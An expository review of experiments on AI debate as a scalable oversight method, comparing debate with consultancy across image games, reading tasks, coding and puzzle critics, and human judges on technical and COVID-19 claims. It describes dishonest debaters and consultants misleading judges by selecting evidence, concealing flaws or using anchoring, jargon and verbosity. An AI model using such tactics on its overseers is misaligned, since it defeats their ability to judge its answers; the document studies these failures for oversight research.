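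The successful lies were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this may be because the rules did not let debaters reveal blank spots. The best way to disprove an 8 would be to show a blank spot where an 8 has ink.

Irving and colleagues also played an informal version with people, who argued about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. The debaters could say anything, but each could reveal only one pixel. In their example, Alice says that the center of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob knows which claims are false, so if Alice lied about a color, he could reveal that pixel and win. The judge can therefore believe her when he doesn't, which allows a single pixel to support a long argument.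 The honest side usually won, although Irving and colleagues give no figures.

### Judges who learn how agents select evidence

The judge in the digit game had learned from random pixels and interpreted the debaters' pixels as if they were random too. The experiment also did not compare debate with consultancy. A later forum post, *my personal research agenda version 1*, made that comparison with digits divided into 36 squares, of which the judge saw four. In consultancy, the consultant claimed whichever digit it could make most convincing and chose all four squares. In debate, an opponent chose two of the four squares to make the claim look doubtful. The claimed digit was correct about 95 percent of the time in debate and 90 percent in consultancy.

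Later experiments with the same setup added pictures of clothing and small photographs, and a version of each set altered to remove simple visual cues. With judges trained on random squares, debate beat consultancy on all six sets, by 5 to 23 percentage points. The experimenters then trained new judges on the squares that agents had selected, using the correct answers. The table shows how often the agent's claim was correct for two of the sets. In these debates, the agent chose two squares and then its opponent chose two.

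| Judge and format | Digits | Altered clothing pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on random squares, consultancy | 90.4% | 50.6% |
| Trained on random squares, debate | 95.3% | 73.3% |
| Trained on random squares, averaged over every possible selection | 93.5% | 72.5% |
| Trained on selected squares, consultancy | 94.4% | 75.5% |
| Trained on selected squares, debate | 93.4% | 75.4% |

A consultant facing the first kind of judge could search for the rare combinations of squares that made a wrong answer look right. An opponent who chose half of the squares made this harder. But averaging the judge's opinion over every possible selection, without an opponent, worked almost as well as debate. The opponent therefore seems to have protected the judge from misleading selections without adding much information. A judge trained on selected squares could handle misleading selections without an opponent,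 so adding one helped little or not at all.

The two kinds of judge also differed in that the retrained ones saw the agent's claim and faced agents that searched only a sample of the possible selections. Random squares were also unusually informative in these images. Random lines from the bridge file would almost never mention the pin, so an agent that knows where to look can contribute much more there.

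One scoring rule made the debates nearly useless as evidence. It let the opponent name the same answer as the first agent, and scored each agent by how much more the judge believed its answer than the other's. The two often chose the same digit, and then neither could gain an advantage, no matter what the judge saw. When the judge saw only the squares and not the claims, it recognized about 58 percent of the digits, slightly fewer than with random squares. This rose to 88 percent when the opponent had to wait until all the squares were visible before naming its answer.

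### Short debates and long lists of facts

To work out which questions suit a short debate, Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, describe the world as a list of features, each a number from 0 to 1. The correct answer is some function *f* of those features, also between 0 and 1. A feature debate goes as follows:

1. Both debaters see every feature, and each proposes an answer.
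2. They take turns revealing one feature each, *N* times per debater. They reveal features truthfully, because the judge could check a disputed one and punish a lie.
3. The judge calculates the expected value of *f* given the revealed features, as if nobody had selected them.
4. Each debater's score is the distance from the judge's estimate to its opponent's answer, minus the distance to its own.

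If *f* depends on at most *N* features, either debater can reveal all of them, so the best strategy is to answer correctly. With one more relevant feature, the judge's estimate can be as wrong as possible.

Questions about whether every item on a list is sound are especially difficult. Suppose the bridge is safe only if all 20 of its pins are sound, and each pin has a 90 percent chance of being sound. Before the debate, the official thinks the bridge has a 12 percent chance of being safe, though all the pins are in fact sound. The agent arguing for opening the bridge shows one sound pin per turn, while its opponent talks about the paint.

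| Turns for each agent | Official's estimate that the bridge is safe |
|---|---|
| 5 | 21% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 15 | 59% |
| 20 | 100% |

When each agent has five turns, one that says the chance is 21 percent beats one that correctly says the bridge is safe. If one pin were cracked, the opponent could prove the bridge unsafe in a single turn. A short debate therefore favors closing the bridge.

The official could avoid this mistake by inferring from the opponent's silence that no pin is cracked, but the judge in the model never reasons this way. Kovařík and Carey's other examples include questions about whether a number of features is odd or even, where the judge could infer nothing from silence.

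Short debates do better when each fact is independent evidence about the answer. Suppose the official starts by thinking the bridge is as likely to be dangerous as safe. One agent has three findings that multiply the odds of danger by 8, 4 and 2. The other has three that divide them by 4, 2 and 2. All six together make the odds of danger 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent. If each agent shows only its strongest finding, the odds are 2 to 1, or about 67 percent. If each shows its two strongest, the official already reaches 80 percent. The order of speaking makes no difference, because each agent does best by showing its strongest findings whatever the other does.

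In general, the judge's error depends on the difference between what the two sides have left unsaid. Suppose the odds of danger start even, one agent has ten findings that each double them, and the other has one that divides them by 16. The full evidence puts the odds at 64 to 1, but after one turn each, the judge puts them at 1 to 8. The agents need five turns each before the judge leans toward the right answer.

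Kovařík and Carey suggest checking whether the result changes when the debaters swap places. If it changes a lot, it probably doesn't depend on what is true. The uncommitted digit game would fail this test. But passing it proves little, since in the 20-pin example the official reaches the same wrong estimate whoever speaks first.

### Why a few checks can be worse than none

The judge may be able to check only some claims. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, studied a listener who can check only one of the two facts on which a speaker's request depends and must choose which. In a debate, an opponent can help with that choice. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Alice writes out the result of every step in a calculation, Bob points to one he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a calculation with about a million simple steps, the judge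 reads 20 bits to learn which step Bob chose and three more to check it.

One researcher tested debates in which the judge chooses which claims to check. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions about them, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description and debated for three rounds. The judge saw only the transcript, but it could ask another copy of Llama, the oracle, whether the description supported a particular claim, and the oracle could answer "yes," "no" or "not addressed." The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

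| Questions allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

Each figure covers 318 debates, except the one for 20 questions, which covers only 39. If the dishonest debater's true chance of winning were still 5.3 percent, it would lose 39 debates in a row about one time in eight. The benefit of 20 questions is therefore uncertain.

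The researcher read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without asking questions but wrongly when it asked them. In about 60 percent of these cases, the larger judge had asked about a claim by the honest debater that was at least roughly true, and the oracle had rejected it. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute." The text reported the payment but did not mention whether there was a dispute, and the oracle answered "no."

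In about 80 percent of its cases, the smaller judge made a different mistake. It asked the oracle about a true but irrelevant claim that the dishonest debater had made. When the oracle confirmed the claim, the judge took this as a sign that the debater's whole argument was better.

A more careful oracle could prevent many errors of the first kind, but not the second. Zhang and colleagues argue that a check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false answer, however the model responds. For instance, someone who checks one of a conference schedule's *J* requirements at random has at least a 1 in *J* chance of catching an existing conflict. The judges in the oracle experiment had no such guarantee, because they selected from claims the debaters chose to make, and a misleading argument can consist mostly of true claims.

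The larger judge also had little room to improve, since it was already right 98 percent of the time without asking anything. The smaller judge had more room, but it did worse too. Neither debater could respond to the oracle's answers. An honest debater might have pointed out that the text contained no mention of a dispute, or that the confirmed claim was irrelevant to the question.

### Equal space for rare and common evidence

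Debates usually give both sides the same amount of space. Cao and Sun (2026) show in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* that equal space can mislead a judge even if all the evidence is genuine. In their model, two advocates hold separate sets of findings. One wants the judge's estimate to be high, and the other wants it low. The judge averages the findings they show and makes no allowance for what they left out.

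In their main example, translated to the bridge, each agent has 100 load tests, of which 20 put the limit at 9 tonnes and 80 put it at 4. The average is 5 tonnes. If the agents get equal space and can fill it as they like, one shows only 9s and the other only 4s. The 9s then make up half of the record, though they are only a fifth of the tests, and the official concludes that the limit is 6.5 tonnes.

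Cao and Sun's remedy is to give every test its own slot before anyone knows the results, and to leave the slot empty if the test's owner withholds it. The agent that wants a high limit then shows its 20 tests with a result of 9 tonnes, and its opponent shows its 80 tests with a result of 4 tonnes. The average of all 100 tests is 5 tonnes, which is the correct figure. Each agent still shows only the tests that help it, but it can no longer fill the slots of the tests it hides with tests it prefers.

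A character limit lets agents allocate their space freely, as does a word limit on a critic in training. Cao and Sun prove that when the sets of evidence are large and this freedom is complete, the judge's estimate ends up depending only on the most extreme findings possible and on how much space each side has, and no longer on the truth.

Fixed slots remove the bias but still waste information. With many tests distributed as in the example, Cao and Sun's formula implies that the variance of the official's estimate is 36 percent higher than if the agents had disclosed everything. The official would need about 36 percent more tests to make up for that.

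The remedy also requires a complete list of the evidence in advance and a way to stop agents from adding or duplicating entries. That could work for a program of load tests, but probably not for open-ended arguments. Equal space guarantees the right answer only if both sides draw their evidence from the same population. If one agent's tests came from the stronger end of the bridge, the right division of space could depend on the answer the official was trying to find.

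### More turns, questions or the whole file

Longer debates help most when only a few facts matter. They also give a dishonest agent more time to stall. Kovařík and Carey describe objections that sound serious and have good answers, but ones that take several turns to give. If the debate ends before the honest agent has dealt with them all, the judge is left with unanswered objections.

Splitting the same evidence into more turns may not help. In the image experiments with retrained judges, the agent's claim was correct for 93 percent of digits when each side revealed two squares at once, but for 89 percent when they alternated single squares. The experimenters had no clear explanation. Taking turns can still be worthwhile. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) considers a listener who must choose between two options based on five considerations but can hear only two arguments.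 Under the best rules for this listener, the debaters speak one after the other, so that the second can reply to the first.

Questions from the judge can bring out facts that neither agent gains by volunteering. Michael and colleagues let judges question the debaters between turns. Detailed lies are hard to invent on the spot, and in the cat-or-dog game questions put so much pressure on liars that Irving and colleagues usually limited how quickly the judge could ask for information. But the official has to know enough to ask about the pins, and the oracle experiment shows that poorly chosen questions can do harm. Letting the opponent suggest a question or comment on the answer should reduce both problems, although that experiment tested neither change.

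Compulsory disclosure stops the agents from choosing which facts to reveal. It worked well on HiddenBench, where each agent had only a few facts. An official who receives all 4,000 pages, however, will probably never find the ultrasonic test.

The official could instead have the whole file and use the debate to learn where to look. The agent arguing for closure would cite the pages with the test and the drawing, and the official could read those pages and the ones around them. Short quotations would then limit the official less, because neither agent would control what else was on the page.

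## Debate experiments with judges who lack the text or the skill

In experiments, debate has helped judges more reliably when they lacked a text the debaters had read than when they could see everything but lacked skill. Most of these experiments report how often judges were right, which doesn't show whether a wrong verdict came from the decisive fact never coming up or from the judge failing to use it. A few studies also examined the transcripts to find out.

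### Stories the judge has not read

The best-known experiments with hidden texts use QuALITY, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions about long passages. Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran early ones in 2022, with people as debaters and judges. According to Kenton and colleagues, neither one nor two turns of debate significantly improved the judges' accuracy. We can't tell from this result alone whether the decisive passages stayed hidden or the judges misread them.

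Michael and colleagues let the debates run longer and recruited stronger debaters. Twelve of their 19 participants came from New York University's debate team. The researchers chose questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone got right with unlimited time, and dropped those that one or two sentences of the story would have settled. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after consultancy, even though the debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies and quoted about 40 percent less of the story.

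Michael and colleagues also found that in 46 percent of judges' mistakes in debates, the debater with the correct answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. Judges were wrong in 16 percent of debates, so such mistakes occurred in about 7 of every 100. These debaters had the whole story and wanted to win, so they had overlooked the missing evidence or failed to appreciate it.

In 33 percent of the mistakes, the judge had stopped too soon, either after a single round or immediately after switching to the other answer, so the debaters had no chance to respond to the judge's final reasoning. Judges had a reason to be brief, because their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. But the penalty was small. A well-calibrated judge who was 90 percent sure could expect to score −0.47 by stopping, compared with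 −0.05 after one more round that settled the question.

Consultancy failed for a different reason. The consultant had obscured the relevant evidence in 52 percent of the judges' mistakes, or about 14 of every 100 consultancies. In debate, an opponent seems to have made such concealment much less effective, leaving oversights as the main problem. Michael and colleagues expect that as skill increases, debaters will overlook less and consultants will conceal more. When GPT-4 argued in place of people, however, judges did no better with debate than with consultancy.

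Akbir Khan and colleagues had more success in 2024 with language models as debaters. Debate beat consultancy on QuALITY questions. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that training debaters to win also made judges more accurate on a similar reading task. Neither accuracy result alone shows what the judges' remaining errors had in common.

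### What marked quotations contribute

All of this depends on the judge being able to trust quotations. Michael and colleagues' software highlighted genuine ones in yellow and listed them in the order they appeared in the story. Kenton and colleagues used a program that searched the article for each quoted passage and labeled it verified or unverified. With quotations the judge can trust, a debate can meet Milgrom and Roberts's condition. A passage that proves the right answer should then stay hidden only if the debater defending that answer overlooks it or has no room to quote it.

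Quotations may make decisive facts unusually easy to bring out in these experiments. Kenton and colleagues note that Khan and colleagues' judges did better with the quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, and that additional rounds did not help. The quotations seem to have provided most of the benefit, and the debaters may have gained little from attacking each other's reasoning. In one of Kenton and colleagues' own tasks, the hidden article was an expert's explanation of the correct answer, so a good quotation could nearly reveal the answer.

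The objection is mostly right. These experiments show that debaters can find and display a passage from a story of about 5,000 tokens that the judge will understand. They provide little evidence about a 4,000-page file, and less about disputes over reasoning. The county could easily check that an ultrasonic test reading appears in the inspection file. The same check on a line from a load calculation would show that somebody wrote it, but not that it is correct.

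Still, even under these favorable conditions, capable debaters missed important evidence in nearly half of the debates that judges got wrong. Quotation is also realistic for the many questions that depend on documents. If the document is short, though, debate may be unnecessary. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, every judge, including the weakest, did best when it read the article itself.

### Judges who can see everything

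Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate would still help when no text was hidden from the judge. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. Three of the tasks had an article hidden from the judge. Five had no hidden article and covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, and one combined text with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and four models of varying strength served as judges.

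With hidden articles, debate beat both consultancy and letting the judge guess without the article, except that the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did no better than by guessing. Without hidden articles, debate still beat consultancy on the text-only tasks. A more demanding comparison is with the judge answering alone, and there the results depended on the judge:

| Judge, on text-only tasks with nothing hidden | Debate compared with answering alone |
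|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

Debate did have an advantage when one agent chose its own answer. Judges were much more likely to notice a wrong answer after a debate than after consultancy, though somewhat less likely to accept a right one.

To see what was going wrong, Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which the strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. Half were about artificial logic problems, such as whether a list of statements implies that a cat named Fae is not herbivorous. The other half were about questions from TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions.

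| Main cause of the wrong verdict | Logic problems | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Judge made a logical error | 11 | 1 |
| Honest debater argued badly | 1 | 2 |
| Question was ambiguous | 0 | 6 |
| Judge was led to consider only part of the question | 0 | 2 |
| Judge needed outside information | 0 | 1 |

On the logic problems, the honest debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, so the decisive fact was in the transcript, but the judge reasoned badly and failed to use it. On TruthfulQA, half of the errors involved questions that reasonable people could read in two ways, so it isn't clear that a single fact would have settled them. The judge in all 24 debates was the same model as the debaters, so these cases can't show how a judge less skilled than the debaters would fail.

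In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues later varied the strength of both judge and debaters on TruthfulQA. Judges with more general ability did better, while the debaters' strength made little difference. This fits the idea that the judge is often the bottleneck, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether the weaker judges lacked facts or ignored them.

### When both solutions are wrong

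In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported in *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight* that debate could do harm. They used programming tasks and ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from colored grids. GPT-5 nano judged debates by GPT-5 mini, and Qwen3-4B judged debates by Qwen3-8B. In some debates, two agents each wrote and defended a solution, while in others one agent wrote a solution and a critic responded. The judge could see the whole problem and had to say whether each solution was correct, so it could approve both or reject both.

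Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equally well in four, and better in one. Showing the judge the solutions without any arguments worked at least as well as either method in nearly every case.

The worst results came from the programming tasks, when two GPT-5 mini agents defended their own solutions. Judges approved 30 percent of the faulty solutions when they saw no arguments, 39 percent after consultancy and 90 percent after debate. When both solutions were faulty, judges were right 62 percent of the time after consultancy and 11 percent after debate. Elasky and Nakasako attributed this to judges concluding that at least one agent must be right when they see two confident agents answer each other's objections.

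The incentives probably mattered too. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal say they gave up on debates between two solutions because neither agent had a reason to engage with the other. If the judge grades each solution separately, an agent gains nothing by exposing its opponent's mistake. Both agents may have known about the flaws.

Elasky and colleagues later offered another explanation for the high approval rate, blaming it on faulty tasks. They reviewed all 1,140 tasks in the original collection and found problems with 646. One task asked for a series of dates with both endpoints included, which gives ten dates for January 1 to January 10, but its test accepted only nine. Both debaters produced ten and the judge approved, but under the test all three were wrong. If many tasks were like this, debate may sometimes have persuaded judges of correct answers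 that the tests rejected.

It is hard to say how much this explains. The February post describes the tasks as already cleaned, and faulty programming tests cannot explain the puzzle results, where debate also did worse than consultancy in most comparisons. The approval rates don't show whether anyone had pointed out the real flaws in the faulty solutions, so the judges may have lacked those facts or ignored them.

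### A critic that is better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues tried again with cleaner tasks and, in some pairings, much stronger models. One agent proposed a solution, a second copy of the same model acted as critic and could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged the solution. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the earlier puzzle set. The skill gap was sometimes large. Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve 62.5 percent of the puzzles alone, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve 12.5 percent.

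They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions. For each of the two labels,

F1 = 2*h* / (2*h* + *f* + *m*),

where *h* is the number of solutions that rightly got the label, *f* the number that wrongly got it, and *m* the number that should have got it but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 60.8 percent of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is right 60.8 percent of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.38.

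The table compares four ways of informing the judge. The fourth column gives the critic's own score for judging the solutions, calculated from Elasky and colleagues' counts of its right and wrong verdicts.

| Debaters | Judge | Judge sees solution only | Critic's own score | Consultancy | Full debate | First critique only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (code) | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
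| Gemini 3.1 Pro (puzzles) | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (puzzles) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| gpt-oss-120B (code) | gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3.5-35B (code) | Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in the first three pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two. It helped where the critic was much better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. All five debater models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage, a common argument for using critics, did not predict where debate would help.

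Elasky and colleagues add a second condition, that the judge must test what the critic says instead of just summarizing it. Claude Opus reviewed samples of the judges' correct verdicts for signs of independent checking. In the three successful pairings, it found such checking in at least 78 percent of verdicts, whatever the format. In the gpt-oss pairing, the rate was 82 percent after consultancy but 31 percent after debate, perhaps because the judge left the checking to the critic. No person verified these ratings, but a drop that large is probably real.

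Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show which one matters more. With only five pairings, the apparent effect of either condition might also reflect general ability. Further tests on the first pairing support the first condition. When Qwen3.5-122B was both judge and debater, the advantage of debate over consultancy shrank from 14 percentage points to 3. A simpler prompt for the original judge reduced it to 7. Making both changes left 2 points, which could be chance. In all four versions, judges scored between 0.83 and 0.85 after debate, while their scores after consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.82. A better judge or prompt narrowed the gap, but the judge still did no better than the critic already could.

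Kenton and colleagues' results fit this pattern fairly well. Their weakest judge could not use debate, and their strongest had nothing to learn from debaters that were copies of itself. Debate seems to help judges in between, which can follow an objection they would not have thought of.

In a comment on the post, Julian Michael, who co-wrote the 2023 study, objected to macro-F1 because it favors judges who approve and reject in balanced numbers, even if they are guessing. If half of the solutions are correct, a judge that approves half of them at random scores 0.50, and one that approves 90 percent at random scores about 0.40. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal replied by reporting ordinary accuracy. Debate raised it by 8 to 11 percentage points in the three successful pairings and by about 1 in the other two, so macro-F1 did not create the difference.

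### One critique and no rebuttal

The last column of the table shows how judges did when they saw only the solution and the critic's first message. In the three successful pairings, judges did about as well as after a full debate and reached the same verdict 94 to 99 percent of the time. For the Gemini models, Elasky and colleagues estimate that the critique and verdict cost $0.13 per puzzle and the whole debate $0.49, not counting the original solution.

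A critic that had not found the flaw before the exchange began rarely found it by arguing with the proposer. The exchange had only two rounds and both agents wrote at the same time, so they had little chance to respond to each other. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant effect from cutting debates from three rounds to one. Human judges may gain more from later rounds, since Michael and colleagues attributed a third of their judges' mistakes to stopping early. Rebuttals could also matter more once developers train agents to use them.

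The benefit did not come from extra text alone. On the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant that defended its own solution. This did not significantly help the Qwen3.5-35B judge and made the Qwen3-4B judge worse.

It is less clear that rivalry produced the benefit. Michael objected that a critic who is free to agree is more like an assistant to the judge than an opponent, and Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal accepted that their debates were not adversarial. The experiments are therefore good evidence that an independent second opinion helps, but weak evidence that opposed interests force debaters to reveal facts. Some researchers see the lack of opposition as an advantage. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) worry that debaters are rewarded for persuading the judge, and propose that agents resolve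 their disagreements together.

Nearly all of these debates were also free-form, meaning that the agents did not have to break their claims into subclaims as they would in recursive debate. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of debate and belongs with the work on gaps in the judge's ability. In free-form debates, however, accuracy alone does not show whether a decisive objection was missing or unused.

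In the results on mathematics problems that Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added in June, the apparent benefit of debate depends on the comparison. With the gpt-oss models, judges scored 0.75 after debate, 0.68 after consultancy, and 0.75 when they saw only the solution. Debate beat consultancy only because consultancy had persuaded judges to approve wrong solutions, which lowered their scores. With the larger Qwen pairing, debate did improve on showing the solution alone, by 0.69 to 0.64.

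In mathematics, the judge had to decide only whether the final answer was right. Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached correct answers through steps that made no sense, so a critic could expose a real error in the reasoning without giving the judge a good reason to reject the answer. If each step were graded separately, such errors would affect the grade.

### Flaws nobody mentioned and flaws the judge ignored

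Elasky and colleagues' counts give some idea of how often the decisive flaw was missing from the debate. When a critic approves an incorrect solution, the judge probably never hears what is wrong with it, whereas a judge who approves one despite the critic's objection has at least been warned. The table shows incorrect solutions as a percentage of all solutions, followed by the percentage that were incorrect but won approval.

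| Debaters | Incorrect | Approved by critic | Approved by judge, solution only | Approved by judge, consultancy | Approved by judge, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 26.4 | 7.2 | 17.0 | 16.0 | 8.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.5 | 8.3 | 13.3 | 18.3 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.5 | 20.2 | 16.0 | 27.7 | 18.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 32.4 | 17.3 | 13.0 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.9 | 13.0 | 11.3 | 13.3 | 14.9 |

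In the first three pairings, the critic and the judge approved similar numbers of incorrect solutions after debate. These were probably often the same solutions, although the totals don't prove it. If so, most of the judges' remaining wrong approvals happened because nobody had mentioned the flaw. The Claude judge gained because the critic's support cut its rejections of correct solutions from 21 percent of all solutions to about 1 percent. It did not approve fewer incorrect solutions than it would have on its own.

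Elasky and colleagues describe the two unsuccessful pairings as failures to use the critic's contribution, but the counts suggest that this is only part of the explanation. The gpt-oss critic approved more than half of the incorrect solutions, more often than its judge would have alone. In those debates, the judge usually had no objection to use.

Their transcripts include a clear case of each outcome. One programming problem was to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The proposed program treated any *s* of at least *n* as possible. The Qwen critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, reached when every other node is attached directly to the root. The judge checked this itself on a tree with three nodes, where the program would accept a total of 3, found that the total cannot be below 5, and rejected the program. Without the critic, the judge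 had approved the program after rechecking the examples given in the problem.

In a gpt-oss debate, the program printed 4 for an input of 0, when the correct output was 1. The critic raised this case but misreported the program's output as 0. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for an input of 0, and approved the program with 99 percent confidence. The decisive fact was in the transcript, and tracing a few lines of code would have confirmed it.

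Even the successful judges may not have checked as carefully as their written reasoning suggests. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal suspect that much of the benefit came from judges accepting a better-informed critic's conclusions without checking them. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, a measure of how many solutions it classified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong about harder problems, which explains some of the drop. Giving judges deliberately false critiques of the same solutions would show how much of it comes from deference to the critic.

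Telling judges to be more skeptical does not reliably solve the problem. The original prompt told judges to distrust the proposer's defense and trace the program themselves. In one debate, the proposer and the critic both correctly said that a program worked, but the Qwen judge rejected it, incorrectly claiming that it overwrote the last item in a list. The line just before the one the judge objected to prevented that.

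## How judges misread what the debate reveals

A judge can reason badly even after the honest debater points out the flaw, as Kenton and colleagues found with a model judge on logic problems. People can do the same, and recent experiments show that much depends on what they believed before the debate.

### Judges who start with the wrong answer

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten technical topics such as supersonic aircraft and mirror molecules. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. The 507 human participants took part in one session each, which in the basic version went as follows:

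1. The participant chooses between two general beliefs about the topic, such as whether anyone has built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound.
2. The participant chooses between the two specific statements and gives a confidence from 0 to 100.
3. The participant reads a debate about those statements, or questions a single consultant who defends one of them.
4. The participant chooses between the statements again.

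The table shows how often participants chose the true statement.

| Format | General belief at the start | Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Right | 47 | 62% | 70% |
| Debate | Wrong | 45 | 20% | 44% |
| Debate | Either | 92 | 41% | 58% |
| Consultancy | Right | 48 | 60% | 58% |
| Consultancy | Wrong | 32 | 38% | 34% |
| Consultancy | Either | 80 | 51% | 49% |

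The improvement after debate was statistically significant. Judges ended up 9 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but with groups this small that gap could be chance. The direction of the changes is better evidence that debate helped. Of the 54 debate judges who first chose the false statement, 19 switched to the true one, while only 4 of the 38 who first chose the true statement switched to the false one. In consultancy, 41 percent of the judges who had been wrong switched, and so did 44 percent of those who had been right. The consultancy judges' average confidence also rose from 57 to 73.

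Even so, 35 of the 54 debate judges who started out wrong stayed wrong, although a capable model had argued against their answer for three rounds. Carro and colleagues do not report how often the decisive fact came up in these debates. It came up at once in a debate they reproduce about American policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s. The first debater said that one such airliner, Concorde, entered commercial service in 1976. The second replied that a government cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist.

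A judge who had never heard of Concorde had only one debater's word against the other's, and could not verify the decisive fact because the rules forbade looking anything up. Some of these failures therefore probably come from a lack of proof rather than poor reasoning.

A judge who has really learned that supersonic airliners existed should also answer other questions about them more accurately. Carro and colleagues tested this by asking 89 other participants about a different pair of statements after the debate. These participants were right 58 percent of the time, the same as in the basic version but not significantly better than guessing.

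### Strong beliefs about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied claims about COVID-19, a subject on which far more people have firm opinions than on mirror molecules. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views of COVID-19 and 34 skeptics, who judged 121 factual claims in 896 sessions. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o with reference sources to cite, and judges could question them. The researchers also tested claims about climate change, but only with model judges.

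| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2%, 71.1% | 63.4%, 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0%, 69.0% | 59.3%, 64.3% |
| All | 63.2%, 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% |

Mainstream judges ended 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy. Less than half of that gap came from judges improving during the debates, and the rest came from consultants making judges worse. For skeptics the gap was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

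As in the image experiments, having an opponent in the debate seems mainly to have protected mainstream judges from being misled. These judges went from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6 percent of debates, compared with 22.9 percent of consultancies. They went from wrong to right in about 15 percent of sessions in both formats, even though every debate had an advocate for the truth and only about half of the consultancies did.

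Judges were less likely to change a wrong answer when they were more confident in it. Among judges who began a debate with a wrong answer, 62 percent of those with low confidence changed it, compared with 50 percent of those with moderate confidence and 33 percent of those with high confidence. An official who is sure the bridge is sound may therefore keep it open even after reading about the crack.

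### The same story told differently

Two debaters can also describe the same facts more or less persuasively. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both models had the whole story, but the judges had not read it.

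Liu and colleagues then altered how one side presented its arguments, leaving the other side's text and the facts of the story unchanged. They applied each of four alterations, which they call anchoring, fallacy oversight, pro-jargon and verbosity, to the side accusing the culprit in some debates and to the side accusing the innocent suspect in others. The experiment used 64 altered debates and 4 unaltered ones, and 369 people judged one debate each.

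Across all four alterations, judgments shifted toward the altered side by 8.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 2.9 to 14.2). If an honest debater would otherwise win 55 percent of the time, a shift of that size against it would lower its win rate to about 46 percent. The estimates for individual alterations ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that any particular alteration works.

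Liu and colleagues also selected the altered debates for their effect on language models. Six models judged each debate first, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved toward the altered side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore come from alterations that had already swayed at least one model, and unselected alterations would probably have a smaller effect. However, debaters could learn during training to select their arguments in much the same way.

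Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the agent accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain this difference, though the difference appears larger than the effect of any change in style. Each story used only one speaking order, so the comparison is between two pairs of stories, and one pair may have been harder.

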